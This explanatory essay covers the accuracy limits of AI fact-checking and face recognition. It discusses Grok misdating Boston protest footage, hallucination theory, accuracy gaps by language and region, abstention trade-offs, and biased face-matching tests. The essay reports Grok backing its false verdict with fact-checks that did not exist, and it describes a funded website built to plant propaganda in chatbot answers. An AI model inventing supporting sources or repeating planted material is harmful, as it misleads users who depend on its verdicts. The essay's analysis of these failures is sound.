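In October 2025, millions of Americans joined the "No Kings" protests against Trump. MSNBC broadcast footage of the crowd in Boston. Someone doubted that the footage was new and uploaded screenshots to Grok, which wrongly identified it as coming from a 2017 rally. Prospect's *Why journalism is our best defence against confidently wrong AI* (2025) describes how right-wing influencers then seized on the idea that Trump's opponents had lied about the size of their crowds. Senator Ted Cruz spread the claim too.

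The footage was real. Boston had held a Women's March at the same place in January 2017, so the two crowds looked similar. But That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”* points out that the trees had different amounts of foliage. Anyone could also have compared the video with footage that local television stations shot the same day.

Grok supported its verdict with fact-checks that didn't exist and a proposed Community Note that raters had never approved. An AI writer had produced a note with the same false date. Grok may therefore have used another AI system's unapproved draft as evidence, but someone who saw both the note and Grok's verdict would have thought that two sources agreed. Grok gave the right date two days later, after the false claim had spread.

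Retrieval was unlikely to help at first, because broadcasters don't usually publish proof that their footage is new until somebody disputes it. Grok could have answered that it couldn't date the video from a few screenshots, and Cruz would then have had no verdict to post.

Chatbots seem to have become less willing to abstain. Prospect cites a 2025 NewsGuard test in which they repeated falsehoods in 35% of their answers about the news, roughly double the rate a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined fell from 31% to zero, so users had fewer warnings that a question was difficult. If every answer that didn't repeat a falsehood was correct, the share of correct answers also rose, from about half to 65%.

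During the 2025 war between Israel and Iran, Grok's accuracy on one fake video improved when people supplied better evidence. DFRLab examined 312 of Grok's replies about the video, which was AI-generated and showed a destroyed airport. Before a Community Note appeared under the post, 31% of the replies said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Grok began citing the note within about a minute and used it 67 times to call the video inauthentic, though it still occasionally said the footage was real.

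If Grok discourages people from writing notes, it may lose some of the evidence it depends on. In a working paper described by Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou estimated how many people would have taken part in Community Notes if Grok had never launched on X. In the three months after the launch, people requested, wrote and rated fewer notes than they had estimated. AI writers have since replaced some of the missing human notes, but they can make the same mistakes, as the Boston case shows.

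### Accuracy and consistency

DFRLab also found that Grok sometimes contradicted itself about the airport video within the same minute. Suppose two people arguing about the video had each asked Grok before the note appeared. If its replies varied at random, there was about a 43% chance that Grok would tell only one of them that the video showed Tel Aviv's airport. Each could then have posted a screenshot of the reply, and asking Grok a third time would not have settled the argument.

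Grok answered consistently on another question during the same war, whether the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. In all of the more than 170 replies that DFRLab examined, Grok said that it couldn't verify this claim.

The variation extends beyond wars. Full Fact staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and published the results in October 2026 as *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims about the most sensitive subjects. But some presented old figures or policies as current, and one failed to answer coherently.

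Several chatbots also gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Such an answer may be right for England, where most people in the UK live, but wrong for Wales. Similar errors recur in languages and regions with little training data.

The clearest evidence on consistency in current models comes from a test unrelated to the news. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four, and the four in each group tested the same skill but differed in details such as names or layout. Each model answered every question six times, without search or other tools.

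The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would get all four questions in a group right, four times each, for 16 correct answers out of 16. If $c_j$ is the number of correct answers in six tries at question *j*, a group's score is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

Each fraction is the chance that four tries picked at random from a question's six are all correct. Suppose a model makes one mistake in 24 tries on a group of four questions. Its ordinary accuracy is 95.8%. The group's score is the product of the four fractions, which are 1 for each of the three questions the model always got right and 5/15 for the fourth, so the score is 33%.

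By this strict standard, the top five models averaged 85.8%, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Ordinary accuracy greatly understates the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which was 6.6 points behind on a single try but 29.4 points behind when it had to be right every time.

The figures are less alarming than they may seem. Two people in a dispute need two good answers, not 16, and the top five models answered an average of about 95.5% of questions correctly on all four tries. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so current models probably do better on easy questions in general. Individual volunteers got 90.8% of the original questions right, and nobody tested whether they could do it 16 times in a row. But people may judge a machine's mistake on an easy question more harshly than their own.

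About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading a picture, often by miscounting objects or misjudging where something was. More time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, going from low to high effort added 42.4 points to its consistency score on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only 3.1 points on visual ones. Counting objects is a different task from spotting a fake photograph, so the test can't explain Full Fact's results. Still, there is reason to doubt that a model that misplaces objects in a simple picture can reliably judge whether the trees in two videos match.

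If the errors had been random, a model that was right 97% of the time would have answered 16 questions in a row correctly only about 60% of the time. The top models did much better because their mistakes were concentrated on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall in consistency came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from questions it got wrong only on some.

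An arbiter could remove many occasional errors by asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. That wouldn't help with a question the model always gets wrong, because both sides in the dispute would receive the same false verdict however often they asked. They might reasonably take the repetition as a sign that the verdict was true.

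## How gaps in training data become wrong verdicts

Asking a model the same question again does not help if it never learned the answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to reply only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

Large models seldom get Albert Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears many times in their training data. Kalai's appears rarely or never. A model can work out the plural of an unfamiliar word from other plurals, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it can't work out one person's from other people's. It has still processed many sentences that state a birthday, so it can easily produce a wrong answer that looks right.

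### What facts seen only once reveal

Kalai and colleagues proved that errors of this kind are nearly unavoidable in a base model, which is a language model that has finished the first stage of training, learning to imitate a huge body of text, but is not yet a chatbot. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a base model's error rate is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

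The model may reproduce facts that appeared only once in its training data perfectly well, but the number of these facts indicates how many were missing altogether. Alan Turing worked out this connection, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. If a birdwatcher's notebook records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once, Turing's method estimates a 20% chance that the next bird will be a new species. This is because an entry picked at random has a 20% chance of being a species that doesn't appear among the other 99. The next bird is in much the same position relative to the full 100.

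For a language model, each entry in the notebook is a statement of fact. Let $s$ be the share of training examples that state a fact found in no other example, $N$ the number of examples, and $m$ the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question. Kalai and colleagues show that, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{error rate} \geq s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

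The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the difference between how often the model gives answers that it rates above a certain probability and how often those answers occur in real text. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be large because people often state dates in the text it is trained to imitate. The first stage of training rewards close imitation, which keeps δ small, so the errors remain.

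An earlier paper, Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), shows that nobody can raise this minimum error rate by much. It describes a simple procedure that memorises every fact in the training data and invents the rest at random. The procedure is well calibrated, and its error rate is close to the minimum.

The proof assumes that every training example is true and that people ask about each fact as often as it comes up in training. Real training data contain errors, which probably make matters worse. The proof also assumes that one fact gives no clue to another, but often one does. The ending of a surname may suggest where it comes from, so a model can do better on surnames than on birthdays. The bound describes a model answering from what it learned in training, without searching for the answer.

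Suppose a model learns from 100 million statements of people's birthdays in each of two regions. In the well-documented region, 5% of the statements are the only mention of that person's birthday, and in the poorly documented one, 40% are. The second term of the formula subtracts about 0.5 percentage points because each person has 364 possible wrong dates, and the third term subtracts about 1.5. If the model is perfectly calibrated in both regions, it would get at least 3% of questions wrong about the well-documented region and at least 38% wrong about the poorly documented one. The simpler rule of thumb skips the subtractions and gives 5% and 40%.

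But a poorly documented region would have far less text than that, and the formula becomes useless when $N$ is small. With 10,000 statements, the third term alone subtracts 90 points. This weakness in the proof is no reason to expect fewer errors in such regions.

The formula also guarantees nothing about true-or-false questions, which have only one wrong answer and which a coin toss would get right half the time. If someone asked the model whether a given person's birthday was 3 July, and it guessed whenever it had never seen the date, a 40% error rate would fall to around 20%. But half of its verdicts on unfamiliar facts would be right only by luck, and the person asking couldn't tell which.

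Miao and Kearns tested the theory experimentally in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). They concluded that the share of facts a model saw only once in training and the model's miscalibration together predict how much it hallucinates.

### Accuracy by language and region

Researchers have also measured the effects of thin training data directly. Kalai and colleagues cite 2023 work by Sun and colleagues on "long-tailed" data, in which a few subjects take up much of the text and many appear rarely. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models hallucinated more in languages with less training text. Larger models did better overall but still hallucinated more in those languages.

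*Poly-FEVER* (2025) tested ChatGPT 3.5 on three sets of claims in 11 languages. On claims about climate, the model was right 74% of the time in English, 40% in Amharic and 36% in Arabic. The amount of training text can't fully explain these results, because the model scored higher in Georgian, which has only a few million speakers, than in Arabic on all three sets. Scores below 50% also suggest that the model sometimes failed to understand the task, which is a different problem from lacking the facts.

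*Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison by region. It tested nine models on 5,000 claims in 47 languages, and fact-checking organisations had rated each claim plainly true or plainly false. Most of the prompts were simple questions in the claim's own language, such as "Is this true?", and the models could not search the web.

Qazi and colleagues compare their results to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overrate themselves. Llama-2 7B, a small model, gave a definite verdict on up to 88% of claims, but only about 60% of its verdicts were right. GPT-4o's verdicts were up to 89% accurate, but it gave one on fewer than 40% of claims. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a newer small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which refused to judge 10% of claims and was 63% accurate.

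Qazi and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 claims about the Global North and 1,000 about the Global South (broadly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America). Half of each set were true. For five of the models, definite verdicts were 6.2% to 12.1% less accurate on claims about the South. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 3.9%, which could be chance. The difference in how often models gave a definite verdict was larger, with GPT-4o, GPT-4 and three others giving 22% to 28% fewer on claims about the South.

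The differences between languages were smaller, with accuracy at most 4.3% lower in Portuguese and Hindi than in English. But Qazi and colleagues had enough claims to compare only English, Portuguese, Spanish and Hindi, each of which has hundreds of millions of speakers. The other 43 languages include those where a model would probably do worst, so the study may considerably understate the problem.

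Qazi and colleagues say only that these differences in accuracy may reflect a shortage of training data on the South. Companies rarely publish the text their models learned from, so outsiders can't count the statements about Nepal in it as they could count the faces in a public image collection. Claims about the South may also be harder to judge for other reasons, such as how local fact-checkers choose them.

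In *Performance unfairness of large language models in cross-language fact-checking* (2026), Wang, Tsang and Zhou tested models on 4,500 claims in nine languages and found that they did better in languages with more resources. Extra training narrowed the differences more than rewriting the prompts did, which suggests that what a model has learned is part of the cause. However, the improvement was greatest in judging which claims were worth checking, not whether they were true.

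In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2026) asked six models to form words from invented ones in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish. The models' accuracy followed the size of each language's community more closely than the complexity of its grammar. But results on word formation are weak evidence of how models handle facts, and four languages are very few for finding a pattern.

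For some languages, the gap seems to have nearly closed. *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions* tested 11 models on 150 questions and found them 95.3% accurate in English and 93.8% in Chinese. Both languages have an enormous amount of text, and health questions are common, so one would expect the gap to close here first.

Current models can still do badly on specialist subjects. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) tested five recent Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, on medical questions without search. Their accuracy was between 87% and 96% on two standard sets of questions, but between 30.5% and 57.5% on a set for specialists. Specialist questions also require harder reasoning, so a lack of training data can explain only part of the drop.

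### Whether search fills the gap

A model can look up facts missing from its training data, so search should help most where those data are thin. It helped during the 2026 war in Iran. On 28 February, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, killing 160 children and five staff. Posts on X claimed that footage of the school came from Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh, an Iranian-affairs fact-checker that publishes in Persian, traced key footage to the school, and Grok repeatedly passed this finding on to people who asked.

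ASL19 (2026), which runs the Persian-language fact-checker Factnameh, reports in *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI: The 2026 Middle East Conflict* that Grok had mentioned Factnameh 560 times in 17 languages by 8 April. Factnameh therefore helped to fill a gap for people who couldn't have read its articles. ASL19 did not check how many of Grok's replies were right, and it says Grok sometimes failed to recognise fake material.

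Factnameh is the only Persian-language member of the International Fact-Checking Network, which sets standards for fact-checkers. It published 92 fact-checks and investigations during the first 40 days of the war. If it had made a mistake about Minab, Grok could have repeated the mistake in many languages, and few other sources would have contradicted it. Grok would also have lost a major source if Factnameh had blocked the crawlers that AI companies use to collect web pages. ASL19 cites a survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations said they block these crawlers and another 22.6% didn't know whether they do.

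Even when the right page exists, a search may not find it. *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2026) examined systems that match new posts to existing fact-checks. The systems retrieved some popular claims far too often and less common ones too rarely. As a result, they look better in tests than they are for someone asking about an obscure rumour.

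### A one-person website and the American midterms

Even in a well-documented country like the United States, thousands of candidates for lesser offices get almost no coverage. In 2026, Ben Torres Ezrick, a former Google employee, used AI agents to collect information about them for the Ballot Brief, a website he designed partly for chatbots to read.

*How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026) describes how the Washington Post asked chatbots for a voter guide for an address in each of the country's 3,100 counties. ChatGPT cited the website Ballot Brief in 22% of its answers, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. The site credited Senator Jon Husted with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated the error. It also merged two California candidates named Robert Garcia into one.

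Ballotpedia, a better source with a staff of about 90, had been accidentally blocking ChatGPT through faulty security settings. This probably increased ChatGPT's use of the Ballot Brief, though it can't explain why Copilot used the site even more. The founder of another AI-written election site, Smarter.Vote, thinks chatbots favour it because it cites its sources. If so, chatbots are selecting pages partly by their format, which an AI system can easily copy.

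*We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) also reports that the chatbots failed to identify the congressional district for an address 48% of the time. ChatGPT told a voter in Missouri about a Senate race that did not exist. Many of the errors came from websites that seemed to be partly AI-generated. A chatbot that searches the web to fill a gap in its training data may therefore repeat another AI system's guess.

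After the Post told OpenAI about its findings, ChatGPT's citations of the Ballot Brief fell to 4%, and Ezrick made several changes to the site. But Anthropic's Claude, which had at first used established voter guides, began citing the Ballot Brief often. A company can fix such a problem quickly once a national newspaper points it out, but a newspaper is much less likely to point out a mistaken page about village elections in Nepal.

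### Planting sources for chatbots

Ezrick meant to inform voters, but the same approach works for people who want to mislead them. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a fake American think tank whose website published more than half a million words in nine days to make chatbots argue for Israel's positions. It published 73 of its roughly 100 "reports" within two days, all without bylines. According to Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, an advertising firm created the site, and the Israeli government paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts.

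The account shows that someone tried to influence chatbots, but not that the attempt worked. Israel is also one of the most written-about subjects in the world, so the site had to compete with a vast number of other pages. Half a million words about a little-known province might be most of what a chatbot could find about it. Planting sources is therefore likely to take the least effort and have the most effect where honest sources are scarce.

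Chua (2026), in *Where Truth Lies*, points out that propagandists no longer have to build an audience. They only need to get a chatbot to use their page, since the chatbot already has an audience and may not name its source. Chua proposes that AI systems check each website as a careful fact-checker would, by looking at how old it is, who works there, who links to it and whether it corrects mistakes. The systems would record their reasons for people to examine.

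These checks would have raised doubts about the Ballot Brief and the fake think tank. They might also reject a new, one-person site, in a language with few speakers, that is the only honest source on a local dispute. Chua recognizes this problem and asks whom one would consult to find the most authoritative source in Kathmandu. Someone who knows the area would probably have to vouch for sources in places like that.

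### Models that don't accept the evidence

Finding a reliable page isn't enough if the model then ignores it. In June 2026, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, tested how seven models weigh evidence against what they already hold to be true. They first asked each model about a claim several times without any evidence, and called it confident if it gave the same verdict every time. Then they supplied evidence that was either correct or deliberately misleading. The models' accuracy afterwards ranged as follows:

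| Verdict before the evidence | Evidence supplied | Correct verdicts afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and wrong | Correct | 25% to 44% |
| Unsure and wrong | Correct | 27% to 67% |
| Confident and right | Misleading | 30% to 72% |
| Unsure and right | Misleading | 25% to 61% |

When a model was confidently wrong, correct evidence changed its verdict less than half the time. So the effect of a gap in training data depends on what the model has learned in place of the missing facts. A good source has a fair chance of correcting a model that has no settled answer about a custom in some small community, but will often fail if the model has absorbed a common misconception about the community.

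Sun and colleagues also tested the models on events that happened after their training. After seeing the evidence, Llama3-8B gave the right verdict at least 95% of the time, while Microsoft's Phi-4 did so only about a quarter of the time. But all 3,995 claims were true, so a model that agreed with any evidence it was shown would have had a perfect score, and Llama3-8B was among the easiest models to mislead in the main test.

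The models in this test, such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now old, and several are small. The largest Llama 3 model handled conflicting evidence much better than the smaller ones, so the best current systems probably do better than the models tested.

Weak evidence may reduce a model's accuracy more in languages with less training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) tested two small models in four languages by corrupting the articles they were given. Accuracy fell further in the languages with fewer resources, and translating Greek and Romanian material into English recovered only part of the loss. People who use these languages may therefore get both poorer search results and a model that is less accurate when the evidence is poor.

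### When declining to answer helps

If neither training nor search provides the answer, an AI system can still abstain. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) treats this as a trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer mistakes on the ones it answers. How many mistakes the system avoids for each question it declines depends on how well calibrated its confidence is.

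In the earlier example, the model got about 400 of 1,000 birthdays wrong in the poorly documented region. If it could identify those 400 and decline to answer, it would get the other 600 right. If it declined 400 at random, it would get only about 360 of the remaining 600 right, so its accuracy would still be 60%, with 400 questions unanswered.

On specialist medical questions, current models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* measured how well each model's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. On one standard question set, three of the five models scored between 0.82 and 0.87. On the specialist set, the best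 score was 0.61, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.41, which means it tended to state higher confidence when it was wrong.

This also undermines search, because some systems save time and money by searching only when the model reports low confidence. These systems won't look up an obscure disease if the model is confidently wrong about it.

Developers' tests encourage models to guess. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know", a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the revised version of their paper that Nature published in May 2026, focuses on this problem. The incentive may help explain why, between 2024 and 2025, chatbots stopped declining questions about the news.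 It also applies to systems with search when the search finds nothing useful.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how sure it must be before answering and penalising mistakes to match. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, answering improves the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right. A test like this would reward developers for improving calibration. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, since a model can abstain, though some questions will remain unanswerable however well it searches. But the penalty doesn't identify the subjects a model is weak on, so developers would have to include enough questions about neglected places and languages to reveal those weaknesses.

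### Who is left without an answer

A cautious system would make fewer false claims about poorly documented places, but it would also answer fewer questions about them. Qazi and colleagues' results for Portuguese show how large the difference can be. GPT-4 gave definite verdicts on 27% of the claims and was right on 81% of those, while Llama-2 7B gave them on 82% and was right on 63%. For every 1,000 claims, that works out as follows:

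| | GPT-4 | Llama-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 219 | 517 |
| Wrong verdicts | 51 | 303 |
| No definite verdict | 730 | 180 |

GPT-4 is a better arbiter than Llama-2 because people could rely on most of its verdicts. Someone who compared them casually might still prefer Llama-2, which answered three times as often and gave more right answers in total. A company that makes its chatbot more cautious therefore risks losing users to a rival whose chatbot guesses, especially where nobody checks the guesses.

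Better models can leave fewer claims unanswered without losing accuracy. In Qazi and colleagues' test with a detailed fact-checking prompt, OpenAI's o1-preview gave definite verdicts on 72% of claims and was right on 84% of those. But checking 1,000 claims with it cost $88.75 at November 2024 prices, compared with less than ten cents for Llama-2 7B. Fact-checkers with little money are more likely to use cheap models, and many of these fact-checkers work in the countries where those models are least accurate.

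Many requests to Grok are in languages other than English, so a system that gave no verdict mainly in those languages could fail a large share of its users. People with the fewest other sources would lose the most. A reader in London who gets no verdict on a British politician can check several newspapers and Full Fact, while someone asking about a candidate for a village council may have nowhere else to look.

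Abstaining can also harm the people a claim is about, because it can make readers doubt claims that are true. For example, a chatbot may be unable to verify a report of a massacre in a remote district because no journalist has been there. If it says only that it can't verify the report, readers may conclude that the report is probably false.

It would be more useful for the system to tell the reader that it found few sources on the district, list them, and suggest someone who might know more. For a claim about Iran, it could suggest Factnameh. For many smaller places and languages, someone would first have to set up and pay for an organisation like it.

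## Face recognition and Black faces: the errors and their causes

Face recognition systems have made large errors on Black faces, and some of these errors persist. Training data explain only part of them, though the usual explanation is that developers trained the systems mostly on white faces. That simple explanation, along with years of testing by governments and academics, makes face recognition seem a clearer case of coverage gaps causing errors than language models are.

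People use the name "face recognition" for three tasks. Gender classification predicts from one photo whether the person is a man or a woman. Verification compares two photos to check whether they show the same person, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it. Identification searches a gallery, a collection of photos of known people, for faces similar to that of an unknown person in a photo. Police mostly use identification.

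Verification and identification both rely on a neural network that turns each photo into a list of numbers describing the face. The system scores how similar two lists are and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that it wrongly reports as matches, and the false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two photos of the same person that it fails to match. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. A false non-match may only mean that someone has to try unlocking their phone again, while a false match can make an innocent person a suspect.

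### Guessing gender from a photo

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the most famous study in this field, tested only gender classification. It first examined the photo collections that researchers used to score such systems. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government collection, and 86.2% of Adience, another collection. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of IJB-A, so a product could have misclassified all of them and still scored 95.6%.

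Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own test from official photos of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. They chose these countries for their range of skin colours and because their parliaments had many women. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into a lighter and a darker half. In April and May 2017 they ran the photos through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose service is called Face++. The error rates were as follows:

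| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The products' overall accuracy, between 87.9% and 93.7%, did not reveal this. Comparing results by skin colour alone would not have revealed it either, since Face++ was slightly more accurate on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men.

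The European parliaments tended to publish sharper photos than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru tested whether this explained the results by looking at South Africa separately. They chose South Africa because its photos were consistent and included many people of each skin type. Microsoft's product made no mistakes there on men or lighter women but misclassified 23.8% of darker women, so differences between the countries' photos can't account for most of the gap.

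The study is much weaker evidence about training data. IJB-A and Adience were test collections, and none of the three companies said which photos its product had learned from. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin might be correlated with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were less common in the training data. Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues at IBM later found some support for this in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018). They altered the skin colour in photos and found that it did not drive the errors, and neither did hair length. Their evidence pointed instead to differences in the lips, eyes and cheeks, and they found that the classifier treated make-up as a strong sign that a face was a woman's.

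### What the companies fixed

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM.

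Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, but neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men. It seems likely that public criticism had pushed the three companies named in the first audit to fix a problem their rivals still had. Amazon's and Kairos's products may also have improved, since nobody had tested them on the same photos in 2017.

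IBM reported that its new version had an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while the auditors found a rate of 17.0%. IBM's figure was lower because it counted only answers in which the system was more than 99% confident. That would be a fair way to score a product that withheld its less confident answers, but a customer who used every answer would have seen the higher rate.

The companies gave much of the credit to better training data. They may well be right, but they did not disclose what data they had added or what else they had changed. They could also have tuned their products to photos like those in the audit, since the original paper explained how to rebuild the test. The repeat audit shows that companies could remove most of the error within months, but not how they did it. It also did not measure whether their systems became better at matching one face with another.

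### NIST's test of 189 algorithms

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested 189 face-matching algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. The photos came from American police mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. Grother and colleagues complained that people had used studies of gender classification to condemn face recognition, which those studies had not tested. But their own results showed that many matching algorithms also had a serious problem.

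False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. On the high-quality photos from immigration applications, the rates were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people born in Eastern Europe. On the mugshots, they were highest for American Indians, and also raised for African Americans and Asians. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men, and rates were also higher for children and the elderly.

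False non-match rates varied much less, usually by less than a factor of three. On the mugshots, Black people had the lowest rate of any group, despite their high rate of false matches. Both would occur if an algorithm gave pairs of Black faces higher similarity scores in general. It would then match two photos of one Black man more reliably, but also confuse him with other people more often. A single threshold for everyone is too lenient for a group with higher scores. Researchers at the Florida Institute of Technology and elsewhere had found the same combination of error rates in an earlier study of four algorithms.

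Several algorithms developed in China were an exception to the pattern, with low false match rates for East Asian faces, in some cases lower than for white faces. Products also varied widely. Grother and colleagues found no detectable difference in false matches between groups for search algorithms from a few developers, including the French company Idemia. So even in 2019, most face recognition products were biased, but some of the best were not. A police force that chose a system based on the industry's average accuracy could have bought either kind.

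NIST still publishes such comparisons in *FRTE Demographics*, last updated in March 2025. It divides people into 50 groups by sex, five age ranges and five regions of birth, and sets each algorithm's threshold so that the overall false match rate is three in 100,000. Because the overall rate can hide a wide gap between groups, it also lists the rates for the best and worst groups and the ratio between them.

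### From one comparison to a million

A rate of 0.00003 sounds negligible, and for unlocking a phone it is. Suppose, however, that the police search a gallery of one million faces for someone who isn't in it. The expected number of false matches is

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.00003 = 30$$

If the person belongs to a group with ten times that false match rate, the same search yields about 300.

This example assumes that the search consists of a million separate comparisons, each with the same false match rate. NIST warns that some search algorithms work differently and need separate tests. The example also overstates the number of false matches for a typical gallery, because NIST measures the rate on pairs of people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, who are the easiest to confuse. If only a tenth of the gallery shared those characteristics with the person, that tenth would yield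 about three false matches at the lower rate and 30 at the higher one, and the rest of the gallery would add comparatively few.

The calculation also shows why better accuracy may not make a search safe. An algorithm with a tenth of the error rate would produce as many false matches in a gallery ten times the size.

### Tests of British police systems

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Britain, where police run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database. The database holds roughly 19 million photos taken when people were detained, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The system uses an algorithm from the German company Cognitec.

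The government had asked the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the country's measurement institute, to test it. NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes how researchers photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 police photos, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people. When a volunteer's photo was in the gallery and the system returned its best match regardless of score, that match was correct in 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

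The trouble came when the person was not there to be found. In the table below, the last four columns give the share of those searches that returned at least one wrong person above the threshold:

| Threshold | True matches found | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
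| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate for Black people was more than 100 times the rate for white people. That ratio is very uncertain because the figure for white people probably comes from a single search. At 0.70, the ratio was only about four to one, but far more Black people were at risk of a false match than at 0.80. A ratio between groups therefore means little without the threshold and the actual rates.

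Black men had a false positive rate of 0.4% at a threshold of 0.80, so most of the false positives involving Black people were for women. But the system was most likely to miss Black men who were in the gallery. At the strictest threshold, it found 83% of them, compared with 90% of Black women and 91% of white people.

A false match puts people in the gallery at risk, not the volunteers being searched for, because someone in the gallery may become a suspect for resembling someone else. People who are falsely matched usually belong to the same group as the person in the photo, so each group's risk also depends on whom the police search for. NPL recalculated its results as if the searches followed the ethnic and sex profile of people arrested in England and Wales, about 10% of whom were Black. At a threshold of 0.70, Black people would then make up 25% of the top false matches. Black women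 would make up 9%, down from 37% when every group was searched for equally often. NPL concluded that the choice of people to search for can affect fairness more than the algorithm's own bias does.

The real database is about 100 times larger than NPL's gallery and has a different ethnic mix, so these percentages don't apply to police work. At the same threshold, a larger gallery would produce more false matches.

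The police were also using an old version of the algorithm, 5.5, when Cognitec had reached 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec says its later versions greatly reduced the bias.

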